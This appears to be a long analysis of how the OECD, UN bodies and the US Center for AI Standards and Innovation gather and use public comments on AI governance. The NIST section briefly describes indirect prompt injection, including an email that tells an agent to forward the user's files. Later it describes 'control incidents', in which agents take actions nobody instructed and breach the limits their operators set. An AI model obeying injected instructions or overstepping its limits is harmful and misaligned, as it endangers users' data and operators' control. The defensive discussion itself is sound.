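Opinions varied more on whether some thresholds should be based on compute than on any other statement, so the average score of 0.28 does not mean that respondents were indifferent. Part of the disagreement was between companies and everyone else. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79).

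### Counts of themes, not verdicts on proposals

The consultation figures count participants who raised a point without being prompted. Nineteen wrote in favour of capability thresholds, but the other 26 did not necessarily oppose them. They may have agreed and written about something else. For the same reason, "26 out of 45" does not measure support among participants, let alone among the public.

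The counts also don't show whether a proposal would work. If the research group had argued for repeating tests in its answer to question five, an analyst would probably have grouped it with the 15 participants who wanted continuous monitoring and testing. A policymaker reading the paper would learn that testing was a popular answer. But the paper could easily leave out the group's reason for testing the final version, which was the useful part of its comment.

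The survey included a statement closer to the group's idea, that somebody should check a system against the thresholds whenever its developer releases a new version. Experts broadly agreed (1.30). But a score shows only how many experts liked an idea and how much. To evaluate the proposal, the OECD would have needed to find out how much test results change during further training and what repeating the tests would cost.

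Suggestions made by few participants could still be included. One participant proposed looking at how often AI systems interact with one another, since a group of systems might behave in ways that tests of one system cannot predict. The paper includes this idea and attributes it to one person, but does not name them because it lists participants' names separately from their comments. It also does not assess whether the idea is better than those that 15 or 20 people shared.

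The paper acknowledges the survey's weaknesses and describes its results as "suggestive rather than authoritative". The survey was small, and all its questions were optional. About 160 experts rated the first statements, but only about 113 rated the last. Respondents interpreted some terms differently, and four complained that the fixed format did not suit people who rejected its assumptions.

As the last complaint suggests, the survey's most serious weakness is that it never asked directly whether thresholds were a good way to govern AI. Respondents who thought they were a bad idea could say so in the comment boxes or the consultation, but the 98 statements were mostly about how to design them. The authors admit this may have suggested to respondents that thresholds were desirable.

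### What the OECD did with the findings

The OECD first used the exercise publicly before the full results were out. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, its AI unit and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, research groups, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post about the meeting, described it as a way to deepen the conversation that the survey and consultation had begun.

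Participants discussed whether AI could have numerical limits on risk, as some other industries do. US aviation rules, for instance, aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per hour of flight. Several people doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI systems, which are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

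The post ended with open questions for researchers, including what actions should follow when a system crosses a threshold. The public consultation's fifth question was almost the same. The 45 participants had given many answers, including liability for developers and compulsory evaluation by outside experts, but none had settled the question.

Schuett and colleagues published the full results in August 2025, ten months after the consultation closed. They presented the results as evidence for policy discussions and called for more research, including on how outsiders could verify that a system had crossed a threshold. They did not recommend a particular threshold, and neither the paper nor the blog post announced a draft standard for governments to consider. The OECD had kept its promise to use the results in research, but a participant who had hoped for a new rule would still have to approach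 a government or one of the groups that attend the committee's meetings.

### An earlier consultation with a draft to revise

In 2021 the OECD invited comments on a draft framework for classifying AI systems. The framework helps governments distinguish, say, a translation tool from software that detects diseases. The OECD published the draft in *Report for public consultation* (2021) on 20 May and took comments from 31 May to 30 June.

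The OECD asked respondents which criteria should be essential and which optional, and whether different people using the essential criteria would classify the same system the same way. A respondent could try the framework on a real product and report where it failed, and drafters can act on that kind of comment immediately.

Afterwards, the OECD said it had made "significant revisions and improvements" based on the feedback. It published a list of 22 contributors whose written comments it considered particularly noteworthy, including Intel, the Government of Canada, the Future of Life Institute and a contributor listed as YesaulTube. It did not say what any of them had proposed, which revisions resulted, or why it had rejected other suggestions.

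Readers of the 2024 consultation could see how many people had made each point, but there was no text for their comments to change. The text did change in 2021, but the OECD published no counts or replies. A commenter who found their point in the final framework, published in 2022, could not be sure that their comment was the cause, since someone else might have made the same point or the drafters might have thought of it themselves.

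NIST used the classification framework in its AI Risk Management Framework, and it contributed to a change in the OECD's own standard. The 2019 Recommendation had described the life of an AI system in two levels, with some stages grouped inside broader phases. The classification framework used a simpler list with one level. In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD described that list as clearer and proposed adopting it, and the Council did so that May. Part of the wording of an international standard therefore came from a text that the public had helped revise three years earlier, though the published record does not show whether any commenter had asked for the simpler list.

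## How do UN advisory bodies and the Global Dialogue use written submissions?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions in 2026, and the UN announced the results as a few totals. Readers can easily find the submissions' broad themes in what the UN published afterwards, but not most of the specific proposals. By comparison, the OECD's consultation on risk thresholds had 45 participants and led to a detailed analysis of their comments.

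The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary UN group of experts, invited comments on its interim report in 2024 and recommended creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The Panel consults outside experts when it chooses, and the Dialogue collected views through a standard form.

### The Advisory Body's consultation

The Advisory Body began work in October 2023 to recommend how countries could govern AI together. Its members came from government, companies, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity. In December they published preliminary recommendations in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) and promised to consult widely before the final version.

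The secretariat asked for comments by 31 March 2024, which gave outsiders something close to a draft to comment on. The UN AI Advisory Body published the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

According to the UN's library record for the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. They came from 43 countries, fewer than a quarter of the UN's members. The Advisory Body also held more than 50 consultation sessions and 18 "deep dives" with specialists, and ran two expert surveys, one on AI's risks and one on its opportunities.

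The UN AI Advisory Body's final report has annexes that list the consultation sessions and deep dives, and two more on the survey responses, but none devoted to the written submissions. The library record gives the number of submissions, and in its slides the secretariat credits the "collective wisdom" of the people consulted. Neither source explains how the members weighed the comments or why they rejected any.

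### What changed between the two reports

Without such an explanation, outsiders can only compare a submission with the two reports. The OECD's comments (2024) are useful for this because they go through the interim report's list of possible UN functions one by one.

The interim report suggested that a future body could review the world's AI policies at least every six months. The OECD replied that its policy database already did much of this, and offered to extend it to more UN members. The interim report also suggested grading AI models on a scale from "untenable" to little or no risk. The OECD pointed out that it, the European Commission, NIST and others were already working on risk classification. Neither suggestion is among the final report's seven recommendations.

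The OECD also wanted the UN to build on existing work. The final report recommended that a new scientific panel work with other international institutions, such as the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. But it argued that existing initiatives left out most of the world, since 118 countries had joined none of the seven it examined, which included the OECD's AI principles.

A third suggestion had less visible effect. The OECD asked the Advisory Body to define "AI", "AI systems" and "AI governance". The final report's executive summary introduces AI simply as a "suite of technologies". The report does recommend a register of definitions for measuring and evaluating AI systems, but a future register would not make the report's own terms more precise.

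Two of the OECD's three points therefore match changes in the text. As with the OECD's own classification framework, a match does not show that a comment caused the change. The OECD also had other ways to reach the Advisory Body's members. It announced a joint effort with the UN on assessing AI the same week in September that world leaders met in New York to discuss the future of the UN.

At that meeting, on 22 September, the leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In it, they approved a scientific panel and a global dialogue in principle. They also asked the Secretary-General for funding options and a proposal for a new UN office, and the Advisory Body had made recommendations on both subjects. Governments could not have negotiated the Compact in the three days since the Advisory Body's final report came out, so the ideas must have reached diplomats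 earlier, perhaps through the interim report or the consultation sessions.

### How outside evidence reaches the Scientific Panel

Governments then had to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work, and outside groups sought a formal role. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, asked for open consultations where outsiders could submit relevant material to the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed two permanent advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society. It also proposed allowing each working group to include up to three experts with ties to industry.

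The General Assembly chose a looser arrangement for the Panel, which can form working groups and "may also consult informally with external experts", according to the UN's *FAQ*. This lets the Panel ask outsiders for help without giving them a right to be heard. The UN has published an email address for enquiries about the Panel, but it is a general inbox, without the set questions or deadline of a call for evidence.

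Joining the Panel is not a realistic alternative for most people. More than 2,600 candidates from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places.

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released its first findings on 1 July in the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members wrote it in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report's account of this process doesn't mention a call for evidence. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests most of the consultation is still to come.

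Outside evidence still reached the Panel through publication. The Panel's job is to analyse existing research, and its report has 386 references. Many are journal articles, but others are preprints, company reports, news stories and posts on a Russian technology website, and one is testimony to a US Senate hearing on harm from chatbots. Documents evidently did not need peer review to be cited, but someone on the Panel or its staff had to know about them. The references include several members' own papers, which is unsurprising because the members are leading specialists who had three months to write the report.

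The research group discussed earlier argues that developers should repeat safety tests on the final version of a model. If the group published measurements of how much test results change during further training, the Panel, which already considers AI evaluation methods underdeveloped, could cite them. But it could not endorse the group's request for a second round of tests, because its reports must not prescribe policy.

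The Panel says it plans to hold "structured consultations" and produce short briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether AI governance measures work. It has found more than 40 types of governance instrument but only limited evidence of their effects, so a submission with data on the effects of one of them would provide evidence the Panel says it lacks. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

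The Panel also plans to take the Global Dialogue's outcomes into account. A submission to the Dialogue could therefore reach the Panel, but only after the co-chairs had condensed it along with all the others.

### The Global Dialogue's form

Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, created both the Panel and the Dialogue. It gave the Dialogue seven themes:

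1. safe, secure and trustworthy AI
2. gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI
3. AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
4. compatibility between different approaches to governance
5. human rights
6. transparency, accountability and human oversight
7. open-source software, open data and open AI models

The resolution excludes military uses of AI. The Dialogue cannot regulate, so another body would have to put any proposal into effect, even one that everyone there supported.

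The UN's digital office invited written contributions from governments, civil society, academia and technical experts, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. Companies could also contribute. The UN made only a modest promise that submissions would "help inform" the Global Dialogue's first session, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. NIST used very similar wording in its request on agent security.

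The form had eleven substantive questions. Respondents used one to choose up to four of the seven themes as priorities. The other ten allowed up to 300 words each, so a complete response could run to 3,000 words. Their subjects included the effects of gaps in governance, missing issues and voices, and examples of good practice.

Five of the eleven questions were about the Dialogue itself, such as what would make it a success and which existing initiatives it should build on. These questions suited organisations with views on how to run an international meeting. The research group would have had to fit its argument about testing into its answer on good practice or its explanation of the themes it had chosen.

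A standard form makes submissions easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions. It also splits up an argument that depends on several steps. The group's evidence that test results change might go in one box and its proposal in another, so someone who sorts the answers by question would not see them together.

### How the OECD filled it in

The OECD used the form largely to show what it could offer. For example, when asked what would make the Dialogue a success, it said participants should agree on basic concepts and base their discussions on solid evidence, and it recommended its own work for both.

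In its answers, the OECD also urged the Dialogue not to duplicate existing efforts and warned that differences between countries' definitions and reporting rules raise costs for companies. For the format, it recommended groups with a clear topic and a specific product to deliver, like its own expert groups. It also cited the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to all kinds of participants, as a successful model.

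The form asked about "priorities for urgent action", but the OECD wrote that its choice of themes reflected its "potential contribution". Other organisations may also have chosen themes they could contribute to. A human rights group, for example, has good reason to choose human rights whether or not it considers the subject the most urgent. The totals for each theme therefore partly reflect what kinds of organisation replied.

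### What the UN counted

The consultations ran for six months and included regional and online meetings as well as written submissions. In June, the UN (2026) reported more than 1,500 submissions, and the figure in a presentation at the opening session in July was about 1,600.

According to IT-Online, a technology news site citing the UN's announcement, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability, human oversight, and AI's social and economic implications also ranked high. More than 500 submissions called for the process to continue after July, which the UN described as an area of consensus.

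Splitting the results by type of respondent was useful because civil society sent the largest share of submissions, and a single total would have made its priorities look like everyone's. The split shows that many governments want help to develop and use AI, while companies, researchers and campaigners mostly put safety first.

The form asked respondents to choose up to four themes, not to put them in order, so the theme ranked "first" for a group is presumably the one that the largest number of its members chose. A government that chose both capacity-building and safety would have counted towards both. The announcement gave no percentages, so capacity-building could have led among governments by a wide margin or by a single response.

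The 500 submissions that supported continuing the Dialogue were about a third of the total, but none of the eleven questions asked whether it should continue, so submissions that didn't mention the matter weren't necessarily opposed. Governments had also already planned a second session without drawing on the submissions. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) gave its date as May 2027 in January, before most of the consultation took place.

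It is also hard to tell what the submissions changed in the agenda. The UN invited them partly to help shape the Dialogue's themes and structure. The co-chairs grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters: AI's opportunities and implications, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights. They had already proposed these clusters in a draft that the OECD's form refers to, and the July meeting used the same four. Earlier submissions or meetings may have influenced that draft, but the published programme doesn't show how.

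### What reached the co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Giving each organisation one minute to speak would have taken almost 17 hours, so most had to rely on their written submissions or on someone else making their point.

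The two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, later published their summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". In shortened form, these are:

1. AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity instead of only gaining access.
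2. Countries remain divided by differences in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps will take sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring governments and others together.

Several organisations published their submissions, so readers can check their requests against this list. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of civil society organisations, wanted ways to pay for capacity-building in poorer countries. The trade association CCIA (2026) wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments. IHRB, an institute that works on business and human rights, used its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to ask for more agreement on incident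 reporting, legal liability, and when to pause or prohibit the use of an AI system. CFG, a European think tank, wanted the Dialogue to address how few companies control the supply of advanced chips. It also proposed a working note on whether future generations could reverse decisions to hand control to AI.

After the meeting, five civil society coalitions tried again to influence the summary. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, set out what they wanted it to contain. They asked for a precautionary approach as the baseline for AI development, bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, and for governments to treat AI's environmental footprint as a central issue.

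| Request | Who made it | Is it in the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Complement existing initiatives | OECD, CCIA, Global Digital Rights Coalition | Yes, as "greater coherence and complementarity" |
| Investment and capacity-building for poorer countries | Global Digital Rights Coalition | Yes |
| Equal footing for industry | CCIA | Partly; the text supports involving many groups but doesn't mention equal status |
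| Action on companies that control the chip supply | CFG | Partly; the text covers unequal computing power but not who controls it |
| Working note on reversibility | CFG | No |
| Agreement on incident reporting, liability and pauses | IHRB | No |
| Precautionary approach, bans and environmental footprint | Global Network Initiative | No |

The matching requests are general, and organisations with different interests could share them. An intergovernmental body, a trade association and a civil society coalition all asked the Dialogue to fit in with existing work. Requests that would have committed someone to a particular rule or task are missing.

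This is partly because the co-chairs were using the list to identify areas of agreement, so a proposal that many people supported but a few governments opposed would not qualify. Safety is the most striking omission from the four areas, since most groups other than governments had made it their top priority and it had its own cluster at the meeting. Transparency and human oversight are also missing.

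Even where the list matches the submissions, they may have had little influence on it. Most of the list follows the themes that governments had set in 2025, and its first item repeats the resolution's phrase about "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" word for word. Child protection is the clearest addition, since the resolution's seven themes don't mention it. Written submissions may have contributed to its inclusion, but so may the speeches in Geneva or the Scientific Panel's report, which covered harm to children at length.

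The meeting's format also gave a written proposal a better chance if a minister or panellist raised it in the room. According to a note for one of the sessions, published with the UN's transcript, the discussions would produce ideas "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary".

Some requests were unlikely to succeed. CFG, for example, raised AI's role in defence, but the resolution had already excluded military uses. A submitter could have learned this from the resolution, although the form's question about missing issues invited such answers.

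### An open process with an unclear result

López argued that the Dialogue had built its credibility "through an open and participatory process". The UN defends that process by arguing that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. The submissions provide some support for this approach. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa. Those regions contain most of the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted.

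Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, welcomed this. They also praised the co-chairs for asking participants what value the Dialogue could add instead of assuming that it was needed. But six weeks after the meeting, they wrote that it was still unclear how far the suggestions would be used. They argued that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of AI's harms, and that another discussion would not help unless it led to action. López had said before the meeting that the process aimed for tangible outcomes, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported.

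Others had similar complaints. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a discussion held just after the Dialogue, where both co-chairs spoke. Its participants wanted more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and inputs. The five coalitions thanked the co-chairs for their work but found that governments and other participants had few opportunities to talk directly. They asked for better ways to contribute for people who could not attend or did not get to speak.

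The co-chairs can show that many people from many countries took part, but their critics are mostly asking whether taking part made a difference, which attendance figures don't measure.

Aneja and Gupta propose formal pathways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. They don't set out the procedure in detail. A simple version would be a public table listing the main requests, what the co-chairs did with each one, and why. US agencies do something similar when they answer significant comments on a proposed rule.

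The workload would be manageable. If all 1,500 submissions had used the full 3,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute could read all 4.5 million words in 300 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks. Translating and sorting the answers would take longer, but staff from four parts of the UN system support the Dialogue.

The harder problem is that the co-chairs are diplomats who need governments' cooperation, and explaining why they left out a ban on social scoring might mean revealing which governments objected. The co-chairs could still publish how many submissions requested a ban and state that governments had not agreed on one. Submitters would then know that they needed to persuade governments, and that the co-chairs had read their proposal.

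### Preparing for May 2027

The New York session will be immediately before or after a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as new co-chairs. They did not run the first consultation, so people who sent submissions in 2026 can't assume the new co-chairs have read them.

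A submission could have more influence this time if its ideas were included in the "common understandings" that the new co-chairs must seek. But governments will have to agree to those understandings, which could make it even harder to include a specific proposal.

The UN page for the session offers email updates but does not announce a new call for written submissions. Global Partners Digital advises organisations to check whether a submission portal opens and warns that taking part in one session does not guarantee a place at the next.

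The NYU Center on International Cooperation had suggested using the months between the two sessions to develop areas of agreement and prepare more structured inputs. The five coalitions want the co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, about halfway between the sessions, and consult people there on the agenda. They also asked the UN to continue its online and regional consultations. Starting early would help outsiders most if the co-chairs consulted them before proposing the themes, because in 2026 the four themes did not change after the co-chairs proposed them.

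## How does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation process comments?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has handled comments in two ways. In 2026 it asked open questions about the security of AI agents and published a report summarising the commenters' views as a group. In 2024 it published draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models, took comments on them, and released a revised draft, which readers can search for a particular idea. In both cases it is hard to trace a single comment from submission to outcome.

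(The centre, since renamed CAISSI, was the US AI Safety Institute when it released the two drafts.)

### The questions about agents

The notice that NIST published on 8 January 2026 contained 24 lettered questions in five groups:

1. security threats to AI agents
2. ways to protect agents
3. ways to assess how secure an agent is
4. ways to limit and monitor the places where agents act
5. priorities for research, government help and learning from other countries or fields

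NIST wanted comments about agents whose actions, such as sending a payment, have lasting effects outside the agent. It did not want general material on AI security, chatbots or the use of agents in cyberattacks, unless the commenter connected it directly to the security of agents.

This would have been a problem for the research group that wants developers to repeat safety tests on the final version of a model. NIST had promised to consider only relevant comments, and the group's two pages are about AI models in general. The group could have adapted them to question 2(b), which asked whether protections work differently when a model's capabilities change. It would have needed to explain, for example, that an attack on an agent might fail in early tests but succeed after further training.

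NIST also asked commenters to state which questions they were answering and to attach any research that was not widely available. It posted comments in full, so it warned people to leave out personal and confidential business information. This made the process transparent but probably kept NIST from getting some evidence, because a company whose agents had been attacked would have good reasons not to describe the attack publicly.

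NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the announcement that accompanied the notice, says that comments "will inform" future voluntary guidelines and the centre's own research. The notice itself says only that they "may" do so.

### What the commenters wrote

Comments closed on 9 March, and the centre's summary is dated 18 May, ten weeks later. The OECD's analysis of its consultation on risk thresholds took ten months. NIST had named Peter Cihon, one of the summary's five authors, as the contact for questions about the notice, so at least one person worked on both the notice and the summary. If the same staff go on to write guidelines, they could easily use an idea from a comment without citing it.

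According to Riggs and colleagues, commenters saw several roles for government, including advising on how to put security measures into practice, helping to share information, and promoting standards. The summary's abstract describes commenters' views but gives no figures.

The three main points of agreement (new threats, slower adoption and the need to adapt established cybersecurity principles) closely resemble the notice. In it, NIST asked which threats were unique to agents, said that security risks could hold back adoption and asked how far they already did. It also described developers as combining ordinary cybersecurity practices with new methods. Commenters may well be right on all three points, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people who thought agents posed no new security problems had little reason to respond.

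The Technology Policy Institute's digest names the commenters and links to their texts, so it is more useful for finding out who wanted what. Many commenters considered indirect prompt injection the most serious threat. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An agent that sorts email might open a message containing instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one safeguard that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. For example, a payment system could refuse all transfers above a certain amount, even if an attacker had manipulated the model's output to request one.

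Commenters most often recommended giving agents only the access they need, running them in isolated environments and monitoring them while they work. They differed more over the details. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, argued for isolating agents in virtual machines, which imitate whole computers, rather than in lighter containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, a demanding standard for today's agents.

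Many commenters wanted every agent to have its own verifiable identity, so that other systems could check what it was allowed to do and quickly cancel its access. Several promoted their own ways of doing this. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, wanted an agent naming service based on web addresses.

The Technology Policy Institute warned that if NIST chose one design for agent identity, every other company would have to build around it, and the design's owner would gain a lasting advantage. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but companies might still have to follow it, since courts could use it to decide whether a company had been negligent, and insurers and government buyers could require it. Only one commenter, a trade association for app developers called ACT, directly raised the effect on competition, saying that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small developers.

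NIST had not asked about competition, which may be why the subject hardly came up. A summary of the most common views would probably leave it out, or mention it as one association's concern. The institute noticed the subject because it was looking for economic effects as well as security proposals.

### Who appears in the digest

The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments, but NIST may have received several hundred. The file numbers in the digest go up to 532, though some could belong to notices or duplicates.

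The digest lists about 70 organisations and projects, mostly companies and trade associations, but also California's privacy regulator and a Japanese committee that works on international AI standards. It does not name Piller, who proposed the "relational architecture" framework, or Piller's company. The institute selected filings it described as "noteworthy", so an omission reflects the institute's interests, not NIST's opinion. Still, many people will read a digest instead of the docket itself, and they are more likely to see Amazon's comment than Piller's.

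The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive also reported recommendations from banking and technology associations. These included publishing worked examples of secure systems and showing how new guidance relates to NIST's existing documents.

Some comments were also read outside NIST. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites OpenAI's response to the RFI and another response to the same request. Commenters can therefore get some use from a well-researched answer even if NIST never acts on it, particularly if they publish it themselves.

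### Looking for the comments in later guidance

In October 2026 the centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing.

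The closest match with the docket concerns the definition of an incident. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing federal definitions did not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Those definitions were written mainly for attacks on computer systems. For example, an agent that a company has given access to its customer database might change a security setting that nobody asked it to touch. Nobody has broken in, but the company should still detect the problem, stop it and perhaps report it.

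The October guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases like this, using the current administration's abbreviation for AI. In such an incident, an agent has taken significant actions without instructions and has compromised the limits its operator set. A footnote compares the term with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in NIST's guidance and in federal law. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

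This change came seven months after comments closed, and it is the one Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to want. But the footnote doesn't credit either company or mention the RFI. The three agencies could have noticed the gap themselves, since anyone planning for incidents in which an agent misbehaves would soon find that the usual definition fits badly.

Other matches are less informative. The guidance tells companies to limit agents' access to what they need, isolate them from one another and route network traffic through a monitored gateway. Many commenters had recommended similar measures, but NIST had already mentioned limited access and monitoring in its notice. The guidance also refers throughout to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, which is consistent with the most common request in the docket, but NIST might have done that anyway, since agencies often build on their own documents.

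The centre reused some of its own wording from the notice. Both documents describe an agent as a model with "scaffolding software" that gives it tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". It is much harder to establish whether the centre also used anyone else's wording.

Two other NIST projects overlap with the docket. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST staff and the centre had started work on "control overlays", which adapt security requirements to particular kinds of AI system. Amazon, Microsoft and many other commenters had asked for overlays for AI agents. The commenters may have persuaded NIST, or they may have been supporting a plan they already knew about.

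The second is a draft guide to attacks on AI systems, especially agents. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The announcement credits a review of the research literature, conversations with experts and work by NIST specialists, but does not mention the RFI. A company that had described a new kind of attack in its RFI comment could now check whether the draft covers it and, if not, send the description again.

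### Two drafts on misuse

The centre's other case began in July 2024 with NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Dual-use foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models that could help someone do serious harm, for example by making it easier to develop a biological weapon. The voluntary guidelines advise developers how to identify and reduce that risk.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of the guidelines. The centre released a second draft in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. NIST wrote that the changes were meant to make the guidelines easier to use and to "incorporate thoughtful feedback". It attributed them to the comments as a whole and did not say who had asked for each one.

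Three of the changes concern what counts as a risk and who should deal with it:

- **Marginal risk.** The centre put more emphasis on the extra risk that a model creates. If a public website already explains how to make a poison, a model that repeats the explanation adds less risk than one that solves a problem the website leaves out. NIST described this change as a further clarification, so the idea was not new.
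- **Open models.** The centre adjusted the guidelines for developers who publish their models for others to download and modify. NIST wanted these developers to be able to apply the advice in proportion to the risk.
- **Other companies and organisations.** The centre added advice for businesses that did not develop the model themselves, such as cloud providers and companies that build products with it.

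The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), shows these changes. Its section on scope limits the document to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces. One of its seven objectives is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary", a qualifier that suits open models because their developers intend other people to have them. A separate section lists steps for eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores, researchers and the public. App stores, for example, can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse.

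The centre also added three appendices, which cover model evaluation, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix is 16 pages long, compared with about 21 for the main text.

On 24 October 2024, between the two drafts, the president told the centre in a national security memorandum to issue guidance on testing AI models and managing their risks. The second draft cites that instruction, so some of its new material on testing may have come from the White House, even if commenters had also requested it.

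### A claim of success

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI, sent the centre a detailed response in September 2024. The alliance later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations".

The claim is plausible because such a group would welcome NIST's changes for open models, and many supporters of open models also favour judging them by marginal risk. But as with the OECD's classification framework, the changes might have come from other comments or from the drafters.

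A reader could test the claim by checking whether the first draft already contained a specific recommendation from the Alliance's response. If it didn't, the reader would look for the recommendation in the second draft and then in other people's comments. An unusual phrase or example that appeared only in the Alliance's response and the second draft would be good evidence of influence. A general recommendation to support open models would be much weaker evidence.

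The same method would not work for the RFI on agents, because there was no first draft to show which ideas the centre already had.

A revised draft also makes rejection easier to see. If the research group had proposed an instruction for developers to test the final version of a model, it could look for that instruction in the next draft. If it were missing, the group would know that the centre had not adopted its proposal, though it might not learn why. A summary of responses to an RFI might report that commenters supported better testing without showing what the centre thought of the group's proposal.

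### Still a draft a year later

The centre invited a second round of comments until 15 March 2025. It accepted them by email or through the federal web portal, whereas the RFI on agents allowed only the portal. It also warned that the public could request copies of the comments under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone following the centre's consultations therefore needs to check the rules each time, because some sets of comments may be easier to obtain than others.

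The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, commented in the second round. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sent on 14 March, included parts of four of the institute's own reports, one of which was not yet published. A working group of 20 people from AI companies, industry, universities and civil society had contributed to two of the reports. The comment therefore gave the centre research that would have been hard to produce in a two-month comment period.

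But the centre had apparently not finished the guidelines by January 2026, when NIST's notice on agents still cited the second public draft. Comments on that draft had closed ten months earlier, and the people who commented would have had no later version to check for their suggestions.

A change of government may have contributed to the delay. The second draft came out five days before President Trump took office. It relied partly on an executive order from the previous administration, which Trump then revoked, but it also cited an Act of Congress, so the centre still had some legal basis for finishing the work.

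NIST's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI, covers some of the same ground because uplift is an important part of judging marginal risk. Its number, SP 2400-801, may indicate what happened to the misuse guidelines, which were numbered AI 800-1. When NIST updated its guide to attacks on AI systems, the number changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, and by the same pattern AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. NIST may have decided to replace the old guidelines with a narrower document, or just reused the number. It calls the new text an initial draft, not a third one.

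The centre might not apply old comments on the misuse guidelines to the new draft. People who sent them could resubmit the relevant parts before 22 February 2027, with references to specific passages.

### Standards under the White House accord

Some of the next US standards for AI companies may come from outside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the White House and six companies signed an accord on AI, and a White House task force is putting it into practice. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

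That leaves little time for outside comment. Even a consultation opened in early December would have been shorter than the 60 days NIST allowed for the RFI on agents. The centre has given people 90 days to comment on its newest draft. Staff would also need time to read the comments before finishing the standards.

The accord's standards could also come from a private body. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up an organisation that regulates its own members' safety and security. The duty to consult on proposed rules applies to federal agencies, so a private organisation would not normally have to publish its drafts or answer comments. It could still do so voluntarily, or the White House could require it to as a condition of approval.

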